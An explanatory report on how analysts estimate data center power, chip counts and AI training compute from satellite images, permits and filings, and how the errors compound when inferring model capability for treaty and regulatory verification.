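# How uncertainty compounds when AI capability is inferred from data centers

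## The steps from a building to a capability estimate

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of chips specialized for AI. Companies use these sites to create AI models and run them for customers. The chips give off so much heat that at most large sites the cooling equipment is on the roof or outside the walls, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of such sites, identifies and measures the cooling units to estimate how much electrical power the computers inside can use. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, 80% of these estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, which is equivalent to 90% falling within a factor of about 1.5.

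An outside observer can know a site's power fairly well, but can know much less about what the AI trained there can do. Inferring capability from power requires estimating several quantities that no satellite can photograph, and each estimate adds its own error.

Capability estimates would be needed most urgently under an international agreement on AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would prohibit training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴. They note that many models near the frontier in 2025 were only slightly above the upper limit. For example, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. An inspector whose estimates are off by a factor of ten could not tell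 such a model from a legal one.

Nobody proposes to enforce a treaty by satellite alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) relies on security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and human sources, and lists satellite images among the less robust supplements. But a government can use satellites without the consent of the country it is watching, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out.

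Governments also have domestic reasons to care. The European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of the rules, says developers must estimate their own totals to within 30%, a tighter margin than outsiders achieve for the power supply alone. Independent researchers are the third group and currently do most of the public work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) lists the public, researchers, policymakers and investors as its intended readers.

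### From watts to training compute

Power is the rate at which equipment uses energy. Watts measure power and watt-hours measure energy, so computers that draw 239 megawatts (MW) around the clock use 5,736 megawatt-hours in a day. Computation has a similar pair of measures. FLOP (floating-point operations) counts the arithmetic operations a computer has performed, and FLOP/s is the rate at which it performs them. People often write "flops" for both, and the names of some units can add to the confusion. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains one of these units, the petaflops-day, which is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or roughly 10²⁰ FLOP.

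Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI internationally. The four with numerical limits all restrict total FLOP, with prohibitions starting between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷. Two of the four also cap processing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s. An inspector can check a cap on speed by finding out which chips a building holds and how many. To check a cap on total FLOP, the inspector must also learn what the chips were doing and for how long.

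The chips could have been used for training, post-training or inference. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. Post-training is further training that makes this raw model usable, for instance by teaching it to follow instructions. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks.

Training compute is the total FLOP used in the final training run that produced a given model. For an observer who starts from a building's power, it is a product of five quantities:

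training compute = IT power × peak FLOP/s per watt × utilization × share of the site given to the run × duration

IT power is the electrical power available to the computing equipment. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and other building loads, and is typically 1.2 to 1.4 times as large at peak. Both are measures of capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the sites it tracks draw 60 to 80% of capacity on average, because chips sit idle and equipment needs maintenance. Since the calculation multiplies capacity by later terms, those terms must account for any unused capacity.

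Peak FLOP/s per watt depends on the chip model, and multiplying it by IT power gives the combined peak speed of the site's chips. No training run reaches that speed, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of peak speed that goes into the arithmetic the model requires. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50% as the typical range for large runs. The remaining two terms are the fraction of the site's chips used for the run and the number of seconds they were used. Multiplying all the terms gives the run's compute in FLOP, since watts times FLOP/s per watt gives FLOP/s, and FLOP/s times seconds gives FLOP.

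A shorter version of this formula has been in use for years. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues multiplied training time, number of cores, peak FLOP/s and utilization, and their method works well when a developer has published most of the inputs. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that the large version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip, or the equivalent spread over many chips. A V100 peaks at 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in the number format OpenAI most likely used. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization and multiplied:

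2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

When a developer reports the chip type and chip-days, an analyst has to guess only the number format and the utilization. An analyst looking at a building from above knows neither the chip type nor the chip-days, so they have to use power and efficiency in place of a chip count, and also guess how much of the site the training run used.

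### From training compute to capability

Most people care about training compute only as a clue to what a model can do. Estimating capability from training compute takes two more steps, neither of which involves multiplying physical quantities.

The first step is from compute to training loss, which is a model's average error in predicting its training text. More compute reduces this error predictably as long as the developer's methods stay the same. But algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets per FLOP through better algorithms, data and post-training, differs between developers and improves over time. Scher and colleagues concede that this is a problem for their own treaty, because models trained at exactly the permitted limit would become more capable each year, perhaps much more.

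The second step, from loss to task performance, is less predictable. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, analyzed the test scores of several thousand language models. They describe the effect of compute on loss as smooth and predictable, and its effect on task performance as predictable only "to a lesser extent". Models trained with similar FLOP differ considerably in what they can do, partly because their developers chose different data and post-training. Among models that had not yet gone through post-training, some scored lower than others trained with less compute.

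The best scores that post-trained models reach at each level of compute follow a more regular pattern. Zhang and colleagues plot them against the logarithm of compute and find an S-shaped curve. In the steep middle of the curve, tripling the compute raises the attainable score a lot, while near the top or bottom it changes almost nothing. The same error in a compute estimate can therefore make the forecast for one test badly wrong but barely affect the forecast for another.

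Scores also depend on how the tester runs the test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that a model's measured performance varies with the amount of computing it may use while answering, so a score taken at one fixed amount can understate the model's capability. Even a correct FLOP figure would not establish how dangerous a model is, which is what concerns governments. Baker and colleagues point out that after inspectors have confirmed that a model took fewer than a given number of operations, someone still has to show that the number is related to the danger.

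### How to read the error ranges

Errors along this chain are easiest to handle as factors. Training compute is the product of the five physical quantities, so overestimating the power by a factor of 1.5 raises the compute estimate by the same factor, whatever the other four values are. Percentages work poorly when the uncertainty is this large, because "plus or minus 200%" would allow for a training run with fewer than zero operations. Even the European Union's 30% is lopsided, since an estimate 30% too high is off by a factor of 1.3 and one 30% too low is off by a factor of 1.43. Wider ranges are usually given in orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten.

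"Within a factor of 3, 90% of the time" means that in 90% of cases the true value lies between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate. For an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP, the range is 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵. If errors in either direction are equally likely, the true value lies above the range in 5% of cases and below it in another 5%. An observer who estimates a training run at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with this accuracy should therefore allow a 5% chance that it crossed the European threshold of 10²⁵.

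To compare ranges that come with different probabilities, or to combine them, it helps to turn each one into a standard deviation. This works on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition and "three times too high" lies exactly as far from the truth as "three times too low". If the errors on that scale follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then 90% of them fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the center and 80% within 1.282. For a range of "within a factor of k", this gives:

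standard deviation = log₁₀(k) ÷ 1.645 for a 90% range, or log₁₀(k) ÷ 1.282 for an 80% range

For example, Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are accurate to within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases. The base-10 logarithm of 1.4 is 0.146, and dividing it by 1.282 gives a standard deviation of 0.114. Multiplying that by 1.645 gives 0.188, and 10 raised to the power 0.188 is 1.54, the "factor of about 1.5" for 90% of cases.

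Epoch AI also grades its published figures for training compute as "confident", "likely" or "speculative", and defines each grade as a 90% range. On the common scale they look like this:

| Estimate | Factor, 80% of the time | Factor, 90% of the time | Standard deviation (log₁₀ units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power of a site | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.11 |
| Training compute, "confident" | 2.4 | 3 | 0.29 |
| Training compute, "likely" | 6 | 10 | 0.61 |
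| Training compute, "speculative" | 15 | 31 | 0.91 |

Epoch AI can still grade a figure "confident" when utilization is the only guess. It reserves "speculative" for cases in which key inputs such as hardware and training time were not reported, as with OpenAI's GPT-4, for which it had to rely on secondhand reports. By that convention, an estimate that begins with a photograph of cooling equipment starts out as speculative, though work on the separate steps may narrow its uncertainty. The bell curve is also an assumption, and it probably makes very large errors look too rare, because an analyst who mistakes one kind of equipment for another can be wrong by far more than the usual spread would suggest.

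### A hypothetical site of 239 megawatts

Suppose an observer estimates a site's IT power at 239 MW, and the owner has not disclosed which chips are inside. The facility power would then be between 287 and 335 MW. The site is large but not extreme. The largest that Epoch AI knew of in late 2026, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, had 1,037 MW of IT power.

The example is modeled on the first group of chips to come online at Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The contents of this cluster are public. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a SpaceX stock-market filing describes about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes the 210 MW to cover only the servers that hold the AI chips, and adds its standard 14% for networking and other computing equipment, for a total of 239 MW.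 It rates the cluster at 278,000 H100-equivalents, or about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. H100-equivalents are the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the cluster's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in training.

Without the filing, the same 239 MW could imply a very different computing speed. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists nearly the same speed, 276,000 H100-equivalents, but at 340 MW, because that site still runs many chips of an earlier generation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 81,000 H100-equivalents at 170 MW for a site in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's own Ascend chips. At that ratio, 239 MW would support only about 114,000 H100-equivalents, roughly two-fifths of the Memphis cluster's total.

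The real cluster provides a known answer for checking a guess about the chips. It doesn't help check the other factors in the product, because the size of a building's computers does not show how much of their time went into any one model.

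## Estimating a site's power capacity

The 239 MW in the example came from a company filing, but few sites have a source that good. An analyst without such a filing usually starts from the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so a site cannot run more computers than it can cool.

### From fans to megawatts

The analyst first has to tell a data center from a warehouse. Epoch AI looks for cooling units, backup generators and a substation at the same site. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, are plainer boxes in a row beside the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks. A substation, which takes in power from the grid, looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables in the United States, but in China it is often inside its own building. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges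 is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

The type of cooling matters as much as the amount when estimating a site's power capacity. Cooling towers evaporate water and have a few large fans. Air-cooled chillers work like refrigerators and have many small fans, which show up clearly only in images where a pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. Dry coolers and air-cooled condensers blow air over fins or coils without evaporating water. At Stargate Abilene, a Texas site where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, Epoch AI saw rows of boxes with 24 fans each and identified them as air-cooled chillers.

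To turn a count into megawatts, Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a regression, a formula that predicts a unit's cooling capacity from features visible in a photograph. These are the type of unit, the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. Two more formulas then give the power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

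facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which makes the cooling capacity somewhat larger than the IT power. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better information. Operators usually publish an annual average PUE, which is lower than the peak because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google's average in 2025 was 1.09.

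One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, shows the method at its best. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and from these Epoch AI's model predicts a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute correspond to one "ton" of cooling, and a cooling-tower ton is 4,396 watts:

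144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but both are for cooling, and converting cooling capacity to IT power worked much less well. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts the IT power of each building on the campus at only 79 MW. Dividing 210.5 MW by any cooling overhead between 1 and 1.2 gives at least 175 MW, so an outsider who applied the formula to the seven towers would have got more than twice Epoch AI's figure. Spare towers may explain part of the gap. The permit confirms that the analysts measured the towers correctly, but it doesn't show how much of the towers' capacity the computers need.

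### How far off the estimates are

The heat a cooling unit removes depends on how hard its operator runs it, and fan speed can't be determined from a count of fans. According to Epoch AI, manufacturers' specifications are consistent with a true cooling capacity anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction.

In practice the errors have been smaller. In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained a true cooling capacity, the model's estimate was almost exactly right. In other cases, Epoch AI compared the estimate with another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. Those estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value, so the worst was too low by a factor of 1.3.

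These checks make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is. The largest error was originally higher, and Epoch AI then adjusted the model, partly to fit the same reference data. A model is nearly always more accurate on the data used to tune it than on a new site. Some of the reference values are themselves estimates. Epoch AI has elsewhere described the discrepancies as a factor of 1.5 or less, which may be closer to the error an analyst should expect at an unfamiliar site.

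The published margin partly allows for this. It puts IT power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value in 80% of cases, so the 80% range for an estimate of 239 MW is 171 to 335 MW. This implies that one estimate in five will be off by more than that factor, although no comparison in Epoch AI's current methodology showed an error that large.

A mistake about the type of cooling can put an estimate far outside that range. Epoch AI at first calculated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers. The mistake is understandable, since the site's fans are slightly larger than those on Google's towers in Omaha. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* describes 172 of them, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) across. But evaporating water removes far more heat than blowing air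 over dry metal, so an air-cooled unit provides much less cooling than an evaporative tower with a fan of the same size. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) now puts the first building at 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter of the original result.

Epoch AI caught the error because 1.5 GW was absurd for a building of that size. An estimate too high by a factor of 1.8 might have looked reasonable and gone unnoticed. For other designs, the method doesn't work at all. The standard Amazon data center, for example, has no obvious fans when seen from above, yet it can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own chips.

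### What permits and grid records add

Public records are the main protection against such mistakes. In the United States, the most useful record is often the air-quality permit, which data centers normally need because their diesel backup generators pollute. The permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each, and the application may include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Developers often install enough backup to run the whole site at peak load, in which case the generators' total capacity directly estimates facility power. Epoch AI warns that backup is sometimes much smaller than peak load, and increasingly so at the largest sites. Relying on generator capacity in those cases would underestimate facility power.

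Permits for gas turbines, which some sites use as their main power source, can overstate or understate what is installed. xAI had permission for 15 turbines at its first Memphis site, Colossus 1, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. For Colossus 2, the company generates power across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In March 2026, Mississippi issued a permit for 41 permanent generators there, with a capacity of about 1.2 GW. Two months later, Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile of the sites' power supply, found that none of the 41 had been installed. Satellite images showed about 59 temporary turbines on trailers, with a capacity of roughly 1.3 GW. The state regulator considered these exempt from permits for up to a year.

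Grid records are least reliable when they describe future demand. In May 2025, the Memphis utility was studying between 260 MW and 1.1 GW of grid power for Colossus 2, and xAI had not made a final request. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the Midwest, was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant in 2026. By summer 2026, one building was operating. Its 369 MW of IT power implies a facility power of roughly 440 to 520 MW, about a third of what MISO had planned for.

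Records of equipment already in place are better evidence of a site's power capacity. The Memphis utility had labeled a planned substation at Colossus 1 as 150 MW, and the Federation of American Scientists reasoned that a third substation of about the same size would carry about as much power. The utility's announcement that another 150 MW was coming supported this guess.

Tax agreements can also help. Epoch AI used one for a data center that the developer Crusoe is building in Goodnight, Texas. Like permit applications, these agreements describe the project as its developer proposed it, which can change later.

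For Abilene, Epoch AI could compare six sources of evidence on power capacity, including the cooling, the chips and direct reports. The resulting estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Crusoe, which built the site, had reported an IT power of 103 MW per building. In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, representing 618 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) notes that this is exactly six times 103. The match supports Crusoe's figure, but Oracle and Crusoe are partners in the project and may have been quoting the same design document.

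### The dispute over Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is a harder test because outsiders published estimates before xAI published its own figures. xAI bought the warehouse in March 2025. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), an article for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that 119 air-cooled chillers were outside it by 22 August. It estimates the cooling capacity at roughly 200 MW, enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in an image from 8 September and also estimated 200 MW.

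In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. Researchers at Epoch AI published a satellite image and replied that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling, as Tom's Hardware reported. Its power supply was also too small to sustain 1 GW for long, even with batteries. The site had no grid connection, and Cleanview puts the turbines in Southaven at 495 MW in late 2025.

xAI's own numbers came out in May, when its new owner, SpaceX, filed to sell shares to the public. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives 210 MW of "compute power" for the first cluster and 220 MW for a second. Epoch AI dates the first to October 2025 and the second to about April 2026. On that timeline, only the first cluster was running when Musk made his announcement. Its 239 MW of IT power implies a facility power of no more than about 335 MW.

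The chiller counts from the previous summer had therefore been low by a factor of about 1.2, well within Epoch AI's stated margin. SemiAnalysis published its count eight months before the filing, so nobody could have tuned it to match, which makes it better evidence for the method than most of the checks described earlier. The 350 MW of cooling in January overstated the power of the computers then running by a factor of almost 1.5, because xAI was already installing cooling for the next cluster. A cooling count at a site still under construction is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the power of the computers running there.

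By mid-June 2026, Epoch AI's estimate had risen to 946 MW of IT power, and it relied less on satellite evidence. The filing also describes a next phase with "over 400 additional megawatts of compute power", which brings the total to at least 830 MW. Multiplying that by Epoch AI's standard 1.14 for networking and other equipment gives 946 MW. Epoch AI then checked whether the site could support that much power. It found enough cooling for about 850 MW and enough turbines for about 900 MW, and took this as confirmation that the company had finished the expansion. That inference is reasonable, but an observer without the filing would have estimated about 10% less.

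Colossus 2 passed 1 GW of facility power some months after Musk said it had. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still gave 946 MW in early November, behind Amazon's campus in New Carlisle. Epoch AI has since raised the figure to 1,246 MW, which makes Colossus 2 the largest site it knows of. Satellite images were good enough to refute a claim that was about three times too large, but they would have been little help in refuting one that was 20% too large.

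### Estimating the present and forecasting completion

When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it forecast when five sites would reach 1 GW of facility power. The table compares those forecasts with Epoch's later estimates. Where Epoch gives only IT power, the table multiplies it by 1.2 to 1.4, the usual ratio of facility power to IT power.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Later estimate |
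|---|---|---|
| Amazon, New Carlisle | January 2026 | Passed by November 2026 |
| xAI, Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Passed between April and June 2026 |
| Microsoft, Fayetteville | March 2026 (borderline) | About 760 to 890 MW in June 2026 |
| Meta, Prometheus | May 2026 | About 810 to 950 MW in late 2026 |
| OpenAI, Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | Passed by about November 2026 |

At least three of the five were late or fell short, and Colossus 2 was also late, but only by a few months. The site in Fayetteville, Georgia, was both late and smaller than expected. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) puts the start-up of the site's last two buildings for Microsoft in June and the whole site's IT power at 636 MW.

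Forecasts can go wrong because they depend on estimates of construction time, which have little to do with the cooling model. Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is completed, which allows time to install and connect the equipment. For the last two buildings at Abilene, it instead estimated the timing by comparison with earlier construction. One of the two looked in March 2026 much as an earlier building had looked in September 2025, and that earlier building had needed about seven more months.

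Owners also redesign sites during construction. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) forecast that the Wisconsin site would draw 3.3 GW by late 2027, when its fourth building would open. By May 2026 Microsoft was regrading the land for nine more buildings in place of the original design, and Epoch AI now expects completion in May 2028. Its forecast for the first building was off by only about a month, but when Epoch AI made it, that building looked nearly complete from above, while the later ones were barely more than foundations.

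Estimating even a site's present capacity requires knowing which buildings are running. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI put Abilene at 0.6 GW in *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) because it believed four buildings were running. Five days later, Oracle said that 200 MW was operational, which corresponds to two buildings. In a March image, the other two had looked complete but had fewer cars parked outside. Epoch AI moved their start date to late May. Its estimate of power per building was fine, but its total for the site was twice too high because it had counted these two buildings.

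### Server, IT and facility power

The two Abilene figures, 0.6 GW and 200 MW, differ by a factor of three. Miscounting the buildings accounts for a factor of two. The remaining factor of 1.5 arises because Epoch AI reported facility power and Oracle reported IT power.

Company statements rarely specify which they mean. There is also a third possibility, server power, which leaves out networking equipment. For the first cluster at Colossus 2 the three figures are:

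| Measure | Power |
|---|---|
| Server power | 210 MW |
| IT power | 239 MW |
| Facility power | 287 to 335 MW |

An analyst who confused server power with facility power could be wrong by a factor of up to 1.6 even if every measurement were correct, which is larger than the cooling model's typical error. Epoch AI inferred that "compute power" in the SpaceX filing means server power. If the company meant IT power, the 239 MW figure should be 210 MW.

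The Stargate sites have the same problem on a larger scale. Epoch AI found that reports about them mixed IT and facility power, and had to convert some of the figures itself. For example, the developer of the site in Shackelford County, Texas, reports 1.4 GW of IT power, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 GW of facility power because of the hot summers and the type of cooling. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) describes SpaceX's total as "nameplate compute capacity", which could mean any of the three.

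All three are capacities, which sites rarely use in full. The 99 sites that Epoch AI now tracks have a combined facility power of 20.4 GW, but at the usual 60 to 80% of capacity they would consume only 12 to 16 GW on average. Anyone who treats average consumption from a meter reading or electricity bill as a site's capacity would therefore underestimate that capacity by a factor of 1.25 to 1.7.

Heat is the most direct outside sign that equipment is in use. SynMax, a company that sells data on energy infrastructure, flew a drone with a thermal camera over Abilene in late 2025. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* reports that all the heat exchangers on the first two buildings were warm, and calls this definitive evidence that AI was running inside. The warmth is good evidence that the cooling was removing heat, but the heat could have come from testing the equipment. Epoch AI dates the second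 building's full operation to 24 December, using the completion date in a state filing. Both accounts may be right, since a building can be warm before it is fully operational.

Drones also need access to the area, while satellites do not. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, could detect useful heat signals at data centers. Each of its pixels covers 3.5 meters, which is probably enough to tell a working building from an idle one, but converting the temperature of a roof or a fan into megawatts would require a separate model, with its own errors.

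### Sites with few public records

Most of the corrections so far came from American permits, utilities and stock-market disclosures. Much less of this information is available for Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimated the site's capacity at 170 MW from satellite images, the cooling model, company statements and assumptions about the chips, and listed no regulatory filings as evidence.

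The estimate there depends more on satellite images. Epoch AI excluded the northern part of the campus because it lacked the cooling that AI computers would need. It looked for colored smears on the cooling-tower fans to tell when a building had started up. Satellites often record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves a colored trace that a stationary one does not. Water vapor above the towers was another sign. In March 2026, one building had vapor above it, while another had no vapor and still had a crane overhead, so Epoch AI counted only the first. It added the second in May, after the fans had begun to turn and cars had appeared outside, which raised the estimate from 42 to 87 MW. A third building raised it to 170 MW in August.

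Some local records exist. A government notice that another building had passed its completion inspection in September 2026 helped Epoch AI project a December start date. Epoch AI also uses the area's reported rack occupancy of about 76% to estimate how much hardware the buildings hold, because photographs can't show how many racks are empty. If the racks were full, the buildings would hold about 1.3 times as much. Less evidence was available for another site in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that site's capacity at 221 MW from images, the cooling model and assumptions about chips, without even company disclosures.

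Company announcements are a poor substitute for permits. In April 2025 Khazna, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, said that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with an image taken 18 days earlier, which showed unfinished foundations. If Khazna meant the framework visible in the images, the steel was only nearing completion in August. The company had originally promised to open the data center by the third quarter of 2025, but by that April it was giving a date of December 2026 for the first phase.

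Applying the usual factor of 1.4 to Horinger gives a range of 121 to 238 MW. This range is probably too narrow, because an analyst who misidentified the cooling there, as Epoch AI once did at a site in Wisconsin, would have few other records with which to catch the mistake.

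## From power to chips and peak computing speed

A site's IT power limits how many chips it can run, but it has to supply more than the chips. Each one sits in a server with ordinary processors and memory, and the servers need networking equipment to connect them. Epoch AI allows for both when it converts power into a number of chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

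Chip power is roughly the most electricity that one AI chip can draw continuously. Server overhead is a server's total power divided by the power of the AI chips in it. IT overhead is Epoch AI's standard factor of 1.14 for networking and other equipment outside the servers.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, according to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives 1,275 watts of server power for each H100, which makes the server overhead 1.82. Multiplying 1,275 by 1.14 gives 1,453 watts of IT power per chip. Colossus 1 had about 139 MW of IT power in September 2024, when all its chips were of this generation:

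139,000,000 W ÷ 1,453 W = about 95,700 chips

The newer GB200 needs 1,833 watts of server power per chip, or 2,090 watts of IT power. For the first cluster at Colossus 2, the calculation is:

239,000,000 W ÷ 2,090 W = about 114,400 chips

Both results are within 5% of the chip counts that the owner reported, 100,000 and about 110,000. But the match at Colossus 1 is weak evidence. Epoch AI lists 1,390 watts per chip there at both 100,000 and 200,000 chips, which suggests that it calculated the power from the chip count. The second match is better evidence because the SpaceX filing gives both server power and a chip count. They work out to 1,909 watts per chip, 4% more than Epoch AI's figure.

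For the GB200, the two overheads multiply to about 1.74, so the chip accounts for about 1,200 of the 2,090 watts. Epoch AI derived this factor from the specifications of the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. It also applies the factor to servers that don't use Nvidia chips, which is a guess about other companies' designs. The equivalent factor for the H100 is 2.08, so an analyst who used 1.74 for the H100 would overestimate the number of chips by 19%. Epoch AI's 90% range for the IT overhead is 1.00 to 1.35.

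### Why the chip generation matters more

A GB200 chip needs 1.44 times as much IT power as an H100 and has 2.53 times the peak 8-bit speed. It therefore provides about 1.76 times as much speed per watt, a bigger difference than any plausible error in the overheads. Epoch AI's directory shows the effect at real sites:

| Site | H100-equivalents | IT power | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
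| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 | 139 MW | 720 |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | 278,000 | 239 MW | 1,160 |
| Google Omaha, since mid-2026 | 199,000 | 237 MW | 840 |
| Google Omaha, projected for late 2028 | 904,000 | 395 MW | 2,290 |

Omaha is the clearest case because Epoch AI assigns every building there the same 79 MW. The first building, which opened in 2024, has an estimated 40,000 H100-equivalents. The third, which opened in mid-2026, has 111,000. Epoch AI projects 401,000 for the fifth, ten times the computing speed of the first building from the same power. The projection assumes that Google will install much more efficient chips in 2028, which photographs of the site cannot confirm today.

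Newer chips don't always deliver more computing per watt by this measure. The second cluster at Colossus 2 uses GB300 chips, which have the same 8-bit speed as the GB200 but draw more power. Epoch AI's figures for that cluster work out to about 1,110 H100-equivalents per megawatt, slightly fewer than for the first cluster.

### Inferring the chip type

When an owner hasn't disclosed its chips, Epoch AI looks at what the company was buying about one quarter before the building opened. For a Microsoft site that was running by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself.

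The purchase figures are also estimates. For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's revenue and divides it among customers. Nvidia has said that its largest four or five customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each one's share. Epoch AI then compares the shares with the companies' total capital spending. It raised Meta's share for 2025 from 11% to about 13%, because the lower figure implied that Meta was spending a shrinking part of its capital budget on Nvidia chips while rapidly expanding its data centers.

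This method works best for companies that rely on one supplier. About three quarters of Google's computing capacity comes from TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, while the other very large operators mainly use Nvidia. Company-wide purchases can't show whether a particular Google building has Nvidia chips. Developers' own publications seldom identify the chips used at Chinese sites. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform and found only one notable developer, Zhipu AI, that had disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips. News reports say DeepSeek has also used them, but its documentation doesn't mention them.

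The delay between a chip's sale and its use also varies, and Epoch AI uses a range of half a quarter to two quarters. The cloud company CoreWeave once reported that installation took about three months and later cut that to weeks, but overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations for months in early 2025. Uncertainty about the delay changes the estimated speed per watt by less than 20% in either direction for OpenAI's whole fleet, which contains several chip generations. An estimate for a single building that opened while its owner was switching generations is less reliable, because the analyst may assign the wrong chip to the whole building.

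### Checking against sales

Chip sales provide a partial check on these inferences. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimated from revenue and prices that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million chips of the H100's generation and 2.54 million of the GB200's by October 2025, excluding versions for China. Nvidia's chief executive put the totals at 4 million and 3 million. The estimates were 8% above and 15% below his totals, well within the factor of about 1.5 that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives as its typical 90% range.

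The estimates for Amazon's Trainium2 chip were less accurate. In early 2026, You and colleagues estimated that 2 to 3 million were in use, with 2.5 million as the best guess. The best guess was 1.8 times the 1.4 million that Amazon then disclosed, and even the low end of the range was too high. The researchers had based their estimate partly on Epoch AI's estimates for two large Amazon sites, so any error in those would have carried over. Epoch AI also estimates xAI's chip holdings from xAI's data centers, so agreement between site and ownership data for xAI is little evidence that either is accurate. Epoch AI says it uses only the independent parts of the ownership data when inferring a site's chips.

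A correction to the TPU estimates again shows how much chip generation matters. In January 2026 the researchers concluded that Google had moved to newer TPUs faster than they had assumed. Their estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5%, but their estimate of computing capacity rose by 36%.

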